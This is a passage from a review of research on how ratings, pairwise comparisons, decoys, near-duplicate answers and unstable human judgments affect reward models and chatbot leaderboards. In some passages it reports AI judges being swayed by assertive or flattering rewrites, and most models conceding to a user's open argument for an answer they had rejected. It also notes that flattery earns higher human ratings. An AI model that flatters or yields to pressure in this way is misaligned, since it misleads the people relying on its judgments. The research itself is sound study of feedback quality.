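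Even so, a developer who both trains and tests a chatbot using comparisons may report progress that would not show up if its answers were rated separately, which is closer to how users read them.

### The same people in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people rate and compare answers, which removed the main weakness of the 2023 study. They used 720 pairs of chatbot answers from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. Thirty-three computer science students rated answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared them in pairs. Two students judged each pair. The instructions left "quality" undefined so that students could interpret it themselves.

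| | Different people in each format (Bansal and colleagues) | Same people in both formats (Dsouza and Kovatchev) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 60% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 28% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 12% |

Disagreement fell from about 59% to 40%. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to the change in design, but one would expect a drop if differences between people caused part of the disagreement in 2023. Contradictions were almost as common as before.

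Neither format made the students agree more with each other. They gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs when comparing and on 54% when the researchers derived the verdicts from ratings. If a tie counts as compatible with any preference, agreement was higher for ratings (86%) than for comparisons (81%). Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore find no evidence for the common assumption that comparisons produce better data.

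They also conclude that the two formats may measure different things, because students agreed with themselves across formats less than they agreed with each other within one. Their measure is kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does:

| Kappa for preferences | All pairs | Without the most disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Two people, both comparing | 0.40 | 0.64 |
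| One person, both formats | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The conclusion holds only in the second column, which leaves out disputed pairs. Leaving them out automatically raises agreement between people, but it raises one person's agreement with herself much less. In the full data, verdicts differed more between people than between formats.

Students also disagreed strongly about mostly different pairs in each format. The overlap between the two sets of pairs was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the difficulty of a judgment depends more on the task than on the answers. But with only two people per pair, whether they strongly disagree is partly luck, so the overlap would be low even if the same pairs were difficult in both formats.

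In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between people and formats. They had 47 business experts write 413 questions about management decisions in Europe, such as how to handle a works council, and evaluate the answers of six leading AI models. For each question, two experts each scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and knowledge of local rules, checked it against a list of requirements, and ranked all six answers.

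They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. An expert's ranking had a tau of 0.77 with the order implied by her own scores, so about 88% of pairs were in the same order. The rankings of two different experts had a tau of only 0.34, or about 67% of pairs in the same order. The orders implied by two experts' scores had a tau of 0.35, so experts agreed about as much when they scored five defined qualities as when they gave their overall preference.

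The checklist helped more, with a tau of 0.43 between experts. Like the error marking in recent translation studies, it has experts look for something specific, such as whether the answer sets a deadline. The 0.77 probably overstates how well rankings and ratings match in general, because the experts read all six answers and could adjust their scores to match their rankings.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found less consistency among ordinary users. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four chatbots side by side, then rank them and rate each from 0 to 100. Tau between a person's ranking and the order implied by their ratings was 0.57, and the same chatbot came first on both measures in only 68.8% of cases, so ratings and rankings are evidently not interchangeable even when people compare chatbots side by side.

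### What each signal adds to training

The conversations in *PRISM-X* followed up *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people rated chatbot answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. They saw up to four answers to their opening question. Kirk and colleagues turned these ratings into pairs of better and worse answers, then used the pairs to fine-tune a chatbot with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

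Two years later, people who had supplied the ratings tested chatbots trained on preferences derived from them. They rated a chatbot trained on everyone's pooled preferences 4.3 points higher than the original, and one that also adapted to the individual user 5.8 points higher. Rankings also clearly favoured both. People in the PRISM study saw several answers together when they rated them, so this result doesn't directly contradict Bansal and colleagues.

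People also favored much the same qualities in both formats. Specificity, length, flattery and attempts to build a relationship with the user all predicted higher ratings and first place in the rankings. Length explained much of the fine-tuned chatbots' advantage. People rated the individually adapted chatbot 1.5 points higher than the one trained on pooled preferences, a small but significant gap that did not appear in the rankings. A 100-point scale can register a slight preference that seldom changes which chatbot comes first.

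In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) provide the best test of what each format contributes to a reward model, because they trained on both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Annotators saw two answers together, rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, and then chose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. The preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the differences in helpfulness ratings.

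When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that annotators make finer distinctions when comparing answers than when rating them. That is plausible, but the calculation makes consistent preferences more likely, because three to five people judged each pair and the researchers kept the three most similar judgments. If annotators tossed a coin to choose between "slightly better" and "slightly worse", all three would agree a quarter of the time, and at least three out of five would always agree. Some of the consistent preferences may therefore be due to chance.

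Wang and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two answers the higher score.

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The weighting multiplies the usual Bradley–Terry penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This closed most of the gap between comparisons and ratings, so plain comparisons seem to have done worse here because they don't record how much better one answer is. Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study had also found that reward models learn more from ratings. Using both signals worked best, and a further adjustment brought accuracy to 94.1%. Reward models trained to write out the annotators'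 reasons before choosing did worse (88.1%) than similar ones trained only to name the winner (90.0%).

The differences are small, and the researchers tuned each method separately. But the model trained on ratings beat the one trained on plain comparisons even on RewardBench, which tests models by comparison. Training and testing in the same format is therefore not always an advantage. Using the same format may matter less when annotators see both answers while rating them, as they did here.

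### AI judges and irrelevant features

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge answers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether such judges are easier to mislead when they compare answers or when they score them separately. They took pairs of answers that four open models had judged and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more learned or more flattering, without changing its facts. This reversed 35% of comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. Scores are harder to reverse partly because they register fewer differences. The models gave equally good answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. But scores also remained accurate when an assertive answer broke the instructions, while comparisons became much less accurate. Evidence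 from other studies is mixed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two OpenAI models often switched which of two answers they preferred when their scores for both were almost the same, but *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable and closer to human judgments. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of AI reviews of academic papers, comparisons outperformed ratings until the researchers recalibrated the scores.

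Tripathi and colleagues tested no human raters, so it is unclear how far this applies to people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which comparisons made both people and AI judges more biased towards length and tone. But people can be much less sensitive to a feature than AI models are. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges almost always preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, while two people who judged 30 of the same pairs preferred them 57% of the time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that an AI judge preferred stories by reasoning models in 98.3% of pairs, while people preferred them in 55.2%. Tripathi and colleagues' figures of 35% and 9% are therefore poor estimates for human raters, though people's comparisons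 may still be easier to sway than their ratings. Researchers could test this by asking people to judge the same rewritten answers, some alone and some in pairs.

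## Comparisons when a third option or a near-copy is present

Ranking four chatbot answers, or picking the best of three, involves relative judgments, just as comparing two does. But when a person sees more than two answers, the others can change which of any two she prefers.

Statistical models of choice usually rule this out. They assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are present. The Bradley–Terry model has this property when researchers extend it to three options:

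P(A chosen) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

Dividing A's chance by B's leaves exp(r(A)) / exp(r(B)), so the score of C makes no difference to the odds.

The classic counterexample is about commuting. Suppose half the people in a town drive to work and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds blue buses that differ only in colour. The formula keeps the odds between driving and the red bus even, and it makes the two buses equally popular. Each option therefore gets a third, which would mean that a sixth of the town stopped driving because the blue buses were added. More plausibly, half the town would still drive and a quarter would take each bus, so the odds of driving over taking the red bus would double from 1:1 to 2:1.

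Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a text version. A chatbot guesses someone's favourite pet and can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline". Adding "feline" shouldn't make anyone less fond of dogs, but the formula cuts the share of "dog" from a half to a third. They argue that human preferences for text can't satisfy the assumption, because almost any message has near-equivalents.

### A slightly worse option can help the one it resembles

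The blue bus takes its passengers from the red bus, the option it resembles. But an option that resembles another and is plainly a little worse can make people more likely to choose the one it resembles. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* with 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. Each option was described by two qualities. In one problem, a six-pack of beer cost 80 cents less than another but scored 20 points lower on quality. The decoy was a third beer, for example one that scored ten points lower than the cheap beer and cost no less. Nobody has a reason to buy the decoy, but its presence made the cheap beer (the target) look better.

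In one problem showing the attraction effect, 44% of students chose a particular car, the target, when there were only two, and 66% chose it when a decoy was added. The effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks after the first session, 93 students chose again without the decoys, and the target's share was 53%, against 56% with them. If we exclude the 2% of cases in which someone had picked the decoy, 109 choices differed between the two sessions, and 63% of these favoured the target when the decoy was present. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when Huber and colleagues counted choices of the decoy against the target. They suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

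The attraction effect is a more serious problem for models of choice than the red bus example. Adding the red bus never increases an existing option's share, but in the attraction effect adding a competitor does. Even most models that allow for similar options rule out such an increase.

Huber and colleagues offer several explanations. One, based on Parducci's work on range, is that the decoy widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which may make the better beer's 20-point lead seem smaller. Quality would then carry less weight in the choice. Another is that people compare the options pair by pair and count wins, which would give the target an extra win over the decoy. Or people may avoid the hard choice between price and quality and make the easy one between the target and the decoy instead.

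The compromise effect also requires a third option, which favors an existing option by making it the middle one rather than by being inferior to it. Suppose raters split evenly between a 50-word answer and a 150-word answer. If the interface adds a 400-word answer, the 150-word answer becomes the middle option. Because people tend to avoid extremes, raters may then clearly prefer it to the 50-word answer, though neither has changed. This effect can arise only when raters see three or more answers, because a comparison of two has no middle option.

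### The dispute over decoys without numbers

Nearly all demonstrations of the attraction effect describe the options with numbers, such as a durability score of 7.2 for a toaster oven. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with options that people could see, taste or recognize. The decoys included a mouldy orange, a hotel room with plainer decor at the same price, and grape Kool-Aid at half strength. None of the studies showed an attraction effect. The weak grape drink seems to have put people off the normal one, whose share fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

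Some of these falls in the target's share are automatic, because people who pick the decoy can't also pick the target. The published percentages imply that, among people who did not pick the decoy, the target's share rose or held steady in seven studies and fell in 12. Chance could easily produce that split if decoys had no effect.

The products differed from the usual ones in many ways besides lacking numbers, so Frederick and colleagues ran a more controlled test with bets. People chose between a safe bet and a risky one, with or without a decoy slightly worse than the risky bet. Some read the chance of winning as a percentage, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel.

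| Share choosing the risky bet | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (507 people), percentages | 14% | 28% |
| First experiment, wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Second experiment (791 people), percentages | 21% | 37% |
| Second experiment, wheel | 34% | 35% |

The decoy produced an attraction effect only when chances were shown as percentages. In a third experiment, people read the wheels accurately, estimating true chances of 73% and 28% as 71% and 28% on average. Even those who wrote down their estimates before choosing showed no attraction effect.

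A possible reason is that people can calculate a rate of exchange between numerical attributes, but not for something like the taste of grape. Frederick and colleagues discuss three cars that differ in price and in miles per gallon. Moving from the first to the second costs $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, while moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, so the second looks like a bargain.

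Yang and Lynn published similar doubts in the same issue. The researchers who discovered the effect replied that it appears only when people are nearly indifferent between the two main options, care about both qualities, and easily see that the decoy is worse. Their reply is reasonable, but it implies that the effect is narrower than its fame suggests.

The attraction effect can also occur without numbers. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2022) notes that animals show the effect without numerals, and that people show a smaller version when they judge the sizes of geometric shapes. It therefore examines whether it matters if a visual attribute is quantitative, like size, or qualitative. Other researchers have found the effect with scatter plots, and some have reversed it by changing the screen layout. *Beyond Numbers* (He and Sternthal, 2023)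 still describes the effect as reliable with numbers and unreliable with perceptual material, and takes the failures as a sign that nobody has properly understood the mechanism.

Chatbot answers resemble the hotel rooms more than the toaster ovens, since raters read them and form an impression. A slightly worse third answer will therefore probably have little effect on the choice between the other two. An effect is more likely if the interface shows numbers next to each answer, such as a fact-checking score and a reading time. None of these experiments used chatbot answers, so these predictions are extrapolations.

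### Turning a ranking into training pairs

A ranking of n answers gives a developer n(n − 1)/2 pairs to train on, or six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. These pairs are not independent evidence. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so ranking them gives about as much information as 4.6 yes-or-no judgments, not six. A rater who misreads one of the four answers can get all three pairs containing it wrong. A ranking also cannot show that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, an inconsistency that separate comparisons would reveal.

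The conversion also assumes that a rater who ranks A above B in a list of four would prefer A if she saw only those two. The attraction and compromise effects violate this assumption.

A more damaging problem arises when raters only pick their favourite from a longer list. Xu and colleagues give an example in which 60% of people like detailed answers, 40% like short ones, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. If they see one of each, 60% pick the detailed answer. If they see two detailed answers and a short one, the people who like detail split their votes, so each detailed answer gets 30% and the short one gets 40%. A reward model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives has to reproduce these shares, so it scores the short answer ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 higher than each detailed one.

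The first two rows of this table come from their example, and the others follow from the same assumptions:

| What raters do | How the developer uses it | Learned lead of detailed answers | Predicted preference for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one of each kind | As a pair | 0.41 | 60% |
| Pick the best of three | As a choice among three | −0.29 | 43% |
| Pick the best of three | Winner paired with each loser | −0.29 | 43% |
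| Rank all three | As three pairs | 0.41 | 60% |
| Rank all three | As a choice among three, then among the other two | 0.69 | 67% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that turning a choice from a longer list into several pairs might be more robust, but warn that it may have other flaws. The third row shows one. When someone who prefers detailed answers picks the first detailed answer, the pairs include her preference for it over the short answer, but leave out her preference for the second detailed answer over the short one. A full ranking supplies the missing pair, so the fourth row is correct. The last row uses a common method that treats a ranking as a series of choices. This method gets the order right but exaggerates the gap, because it still applies the assumption to the choice among three answers.

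### How good answers can lower their own scores

The uneven mix of answers in this example isn't a freak case. Raters usually judge answers that the chatbot itself has written, and a decent chatbot mostly writes the kind that people like. Popular answers then compete mainly with each other. Xu and colleagues work out when this leads to the wrong result. Let q be the probability that any given answer is of the popular kind, and n the number of answers on display. With enough data, the reward model favours the unpopular kind if the share of people who like the popular kind is below

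F = (q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ)

F is the average share of popular answers in the lists that contain both kinds. So the reward model goes wrong when popular answers make up a smaller share of the answers chosen than of the answers shown.

Let q be the probability that the chatbot writes the kind of answer most people prefer, and F the share of people who must prefer that kind for training to make it more common. When people choose between two answers, F is always 50%, so training favors the majority's preference. When they choose among four and q = 0.8, F is 66%, so training favors the minority's preference even if 65% of people disagree with it. At q = 0.9, F rises to 71%. In the paper's simulations, 60% of people preferred one of two kinds of message, and the initial chatbot produced that kind 80% of the time. Chatbots trained on pairs came to write the majority's preferred kind consistently,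 while those trained on larger sets consistently wrote the other. Direct preference optimization fails in the same way.

They also tried it with a real reward model and one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 tended to add some information about the physicist. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs, with one answer from each chatbot, picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. Another reward model was trained on 800 lists, each with three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The simulated raters still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but this reward model did worse than random guessing and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. This happened because the three GPT-4 answers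 split the 70% and got about 23% each, less than the 30% that went to the single short answer.

The experiment shows that the problem can occur in a working reward model, but not how common it is. It used one question, simulated raters with two sharply different tastes, and a mix of answers that the researchers chose to produce the problem. Real answers to one question are rarely interchangeable, so votes would split less evenly. The problem is also easy to avoid by using ordinary comparisons. It matters most for products that offer several suggestions and learn from the one a person picks, such as software that drafts replies for customer service staff.

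Some training methods can give wrong results even when people compare only two messages at a time. Inclusive learning, which is meant to make a chatbot reflect the variety of tastes in the population, uses the probability that the chatbot writes a message as that message's score. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which the chatbot can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer another, which it can phrase in m ways. The method trains the chatbot to make each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the second, so it expresses the first idea with probability 15 / (15 + m). This is the correct 60% if m is 10, but only 13% if m is 100. Long messages have many more possible phrasings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers that most people don't want.

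### Comparing whole groups at once

Having people compare groups also produces more pairs from each judgment. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface for training simulated robots. A circular chart sorts clips of the robot's behaviour by similarity. The user selects two groups, moves any clips that don't fit, and decides which group is better.

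If one group has five clips and the other three, this judgment implies 15 pairs. An earlier system used all of them. Kompatscher and colleagues found that robots trained this way often got stuck in mediocre behaviour, so their software draws only as many pairs as the larger group has clips, here five, and includes every clip at least once. The software still assumes that the clip from the better group is the better one in each pair, though the user may never have compared those two clips.

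Ten people who work with reinforcement learning used both this interface and ordinary comparisons to train a hopping robot, for 21 minutes each.

| | Ordinary comparisons | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average score of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The group interface also produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and the better robot in seven of ten cases, but with only ten people the difference in the robots' scores was not significant. The error rates are also hard to compare, because the experts partly chose what to compare and may have chosen easier cases, and because pairs from one group judgment tend to be right or wrong together. Participants found the group interface more useful, but harder to use and more mentally demanding.

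The reported 69% improvement comes from simulated users, who made 400 judgments with each method. Judging groups produced more preferences for training. When both methods were given the same number of preferences, the group interface had only a small advantage, which could be chance (p = 0.08), and groups suggested by the software alone did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups therefore seem to help mostly because they yield more data per minute. The study didn't test whether people's preference between two clips changed depending on which other clips were on the screen. The experts also had an explicit rule to apply (prefer the robot that moves farther to the right, then the one that is higher), so the other clips were less likely to sway them than if they had been asked which answer is better.

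### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

The problems above involve three or more options, but similarity also affects comparisons of two, so developers can't avoid its effects by sticking to pairs. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer or call a tie. The site ranks the chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a single score. If one score is enough, the results of chatbots A and B against other opponents determine how often A should beat B.

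Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Meta released Llama 3 70B together with a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. Based on the two models' results against shared opponents, the larger one should win 60.3% of their direct contests. Leaving out ties, it won 64.7% of 7,797 contests.

To see whether this is typical, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

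ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = k × (r(A) − r(B))

For unrelated models, k is 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A larger k means that the votes are more decisive, or more one-sided, than the gap in scores implies. They estimated k for three kinds of relatives, using 1.14 million votes that were not ties:

| Relation | Example | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
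| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. The multiplier is larger for more closely related models. A simpler check, which compared direct results with results against shared opponents and didn't use the formula, gave similar figures.

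Their main explanation is correlated noise. Suppose a voter's impression of an answer is the model's score plus some noise, which includes everything that makes this answer more or less appealing to this voter than usual. If two models are unrelated, the noise in one impression tells us little about the noise in the other. If both come from the same lab, they may share a fondness for bullet points or misunderstand the same question, so the voter likes or dislikes both. In a comparison the shared part cancels, which leaves less noise to hide the difference in quality. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' noise and ρ₀ is the correlation for unrelated models, then

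k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

A k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions if unrelated models share no noise, and to a higher correlation if they do.

This qualifies the argument that Metz and colleagues make for comparisons. A reference item cancels whatever affects both answers equally, but it cancels more when the answers are alike, so the scale stretches by a different amount from pair to pair. Comparisons between related models are more precise, but they are on a different scale from comparisons between unrelated models, and a single score per model can't represent both.

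Bakshi and colleagues can't prove that this is the mechanism. Lasting differences between voters could produce the same pattern, for example if some always like one lab's style and others never do. They do rule out several other explanations. Arena often pits a new model against its predecessor soon after launch, but the effect for versions grew when they dropped each model's first four weeks, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other showed no effect (k = 0.99). The multipliers also stayed above 1 for English questions, for coding questions and when they gave each model a separate score for each of 20 topics.

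The treatment of ties matters more. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions and 43% between sizes, but only 35% between unrelated models. So people tend to find near-copies either equally good or clearly different. Removing ties could make votes between related models look more decisive than they are, because it would discard many of the doubtful cases. With a model that includes ties, k for versions dropped to 1.21, while the values for sizes and for models from the same lab barely changed (1.23 and 1.13). Counting ties as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowered all three, to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The effect for versions is therefore real but uncertain in size, and it rests on only 17 pairs of models.

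A smaller set of 135,634 votes on newer models from 2025 shows an effect in the same direction, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together, the multipliers differ significantly from 1, but the set is too small to settle each value separately. It includes the text of the answers, so Bakshi and colleagues could measure how similar they were. Overlap in wording predicted decisive votes so well that knowing which models were related added almost nothing to the prediction. In a set of votes from 2024, similar formatting was the best predictor, and knowing which models were related still improved the prediction. In both sets, similarity of wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similarity of meaning did. This fits the idea that voters judge near-copies on the few details in which they differ, but it is only a correlation, since related models write alike for many reasons.

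The effect hardly matters for the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so correcting for relatives moved no model by more than three places and never reversed the order of two versions or two sizes of a model. The effect matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. The ordinary scores put the log-odds of such a win about 9% too close to even. A correction with six extra parameters roughly halved this error and predicted new votes slightly better, mostly by predicting ties. But when the researchers held the correction fixed and applied it to later models, they couldn't establish that it improved the predicted win rates. Direct votes between the two versions are more dependable. In simulations, about 260 of them gave the win rate to within three points, while estimates from votes against other models stayed about 2.5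 points off however many votes were used.

### Three answers, and the step to reward models

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so we can't tell from its votes whether a near-copy takes votes from the model it resembles, as the blue bus takes riders from the red bus. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with AI judges instead of people. Eight models answered 200 questions, and four other models made 138,400 judgments, each picking the best of two or three answers. The researchers compared sets of answers from two related models and one unrelated model with sets in which another unrelated model, of similar strength, replaced one of the related models.

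The near-copy raised the odds that judges chose the outsider over the remaining relative by about 10% (0.10 in log-odds, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.16). In the bus example these odds double, an increase of 0.69 in log-odds, so the measured effect is about a seventh as large. When the researchers compared choices only within the same question, the overall estimate fell to 0.03, which could be chance, though the effect remained clear for two of the four judges. Part of the overall effect may therefore arise because related models do well and badly on the same questions.

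There is less evidence from people. In the PRISM data, people's ratings of answers on the same screen had a correlation of 0.50 when the answers came from versions of the same model and 0.14 when they came from unrelated models, as the shared-noise explanation predicts. But the presence of a near-copy clearly reduced the votes for the other version in only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

It is unclear whether any of this affects reward models. Training data for a chatbot often mix pairs of answers from the same model, which are the closest to near-copies, with pairs from different models. If people judge same-model pairs more decisively, a reward model that treats all pairs alike would misjudge how much better one answer is than another. Bakshi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because Arena's scores average a model's performance over many questions, while a reward model scores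 one answer to one question. Part of the effect may come from the averaging.

They looked for this effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, collected around 2020, and call the result inconclusive. Pairs from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, which seems to support the hypothesis, but the multiplier was only 1.02 in the part of the data meant for training reward models. Contrary to the hypothesis, comparisons also became less decisive as the summaries grew more alike.

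## Whether people hold to their own judgments

A decoy or a near-copy can distort a person's preference only if she already has one. In a 1995 paper, *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic, who ran the betting experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, argued that people often have no finished ranking of their options. When asked, they construct a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. On this view, a student who sets a higher price on the long shot but chooses the safe bet has constructed two preferences, one for each question, rather than misreported a single one.

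If Slovic is right, the same person might judge the same chatbot answer differently on another day, whatever the feedback format. Two papers from 2026, one on comparisons and the other on ratings, argue that this is a serious problem for RLHF.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they preferred. The researchers then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

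In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick with chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. For ten of these choices, a new page then showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to explain the choice. In four of the ten cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It didn't show the other answer or indicate whether the one shown had been A or B.

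Eleven participants objected to a total of 18 of the 200 swaps, and the other 91% went unnoticed. AI models then sorted the justifications by which answer they described, and a manual check followed.

| Justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objects that this is not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Describes the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Describes the answer on the page | 21% |
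| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

The third row contains the clearest cases of choice blindness. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

But such cases make up only a fifth of the total. In the second row, people apparently remembered what they had chosen and wrote about it without checking the page. These justifications and the objections, which all show some memory of the real choice, make up 43.5% of the total. Vague remarks such as "Good response. I like it" could come from someone who just wanted to finish. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

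The experiment measures whether people notice that someone has swapped their answer. It doesn't measure whether they would choose differently if they saw the same pair again, which Wu leaves to future work. Someone can reliably prefer answer A and still overlook a swap. In ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers, and the software stores the first click, which the swap in the experiment did not affect.

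The experiment also can't show that comparisons are less stable than ratings, because nobody in it gave ratings. Choice blindness occurs with ratings too. In a 2012 study, people rated their agreement with moral statements on a scale and missed half to two-thirds of the answers that the researchers had reversed. The best direct evidence on stability is still the 2018 translation experiment, in which comparisons appeared somewhat more stable, but it was too small to settle the question.

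Given this result, asking raters to confirm their choices probably catches few misclicks, and the reasons they write may not be the ones that led to the choice. Explaining a misclick could also lead raters to prefer the option they clicked by mistake. In earlier experiments, people who had defended a face swapped in for the one they chose tended to favour it later, and reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions.

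Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its raters 63% of the time. If one answer in each pair is truly better, and the participants and the original raters identify it independently and equally often, 56.1% agreement means that each group is right about 67% of the time. But disagreement between people does not show that individuals are inconsistent, because two people with firm but different tastes would also disagree.

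AI judges had a different weakness, which was a tendency to give in to open argument. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected, nine of them almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But when Wu argued openly for the rejected answer, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

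To find out how much unstable labels would matter, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after flipping a random share of them. The reward signal was the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer in 8,552 other pairs. Halving this gap took 16.3% flipped labels for a small model with 86 million parameters and 32.6% for one with 2 billion. Pairwise accuracy, which is how often the preferred answer gets the higher score, fell much more slowly. These are the figures for the smaller model:

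| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If people prefer the better answer with probability p, and a share s of the labels flips at random, then

recorded preference = (1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2s) × (p − 0.5)

As long as fewer than half of the labels flip at random, the better answer still wins most of the recorded comparisons and keeps the higher score, but its lead shrinks. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers an 88% preference to 73%, which halves the gap in scores from 2 points to 1. Random flips thus act like a change in the scale of the scores. For such a pair, the halfway point calculated from random flips alone lies between the two values that Wu measured.

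The experiment therefore shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the gaps, but it doesn't measure how often people's own labels are wrong. The loss of accuracy is also more serious than it looks. With half the labels flipped, the training data contain no information about preferences, so the 17.4 points are the model's whole lead over guessing. Flipping 30% of the labels removed a quarter of that lead. Models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

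When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the smaller model changed its preference in 40% of the test pairs, compared with only 23% when the 30% with the largest gaps were flipped. Raters are most likely to waver on close calls, but wavering differs from Wu's flips, which reversed every label in the targeted group. A person who wavers between two answers picks each about half the time, which adds noise to these pairs without teaching the model the opposite order.

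### Ratings without an opinion behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human feedback contains many such "non-attitudes". They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences people construct on the spot, errors in carrying out the task, and genuine preferences, which can still be unsettled.

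Four proposed tests check whether a rater's judgments are stable. The rater can judge the same item again later, judge a reworded version of it, see the options in a different order, or judge several items that involve the same value. A rater who judges the same item differently the second time probably has no opinion about it, and one whose judgment changes with the rewording is probably constructing an opinion from the wording. None of the tests detects a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

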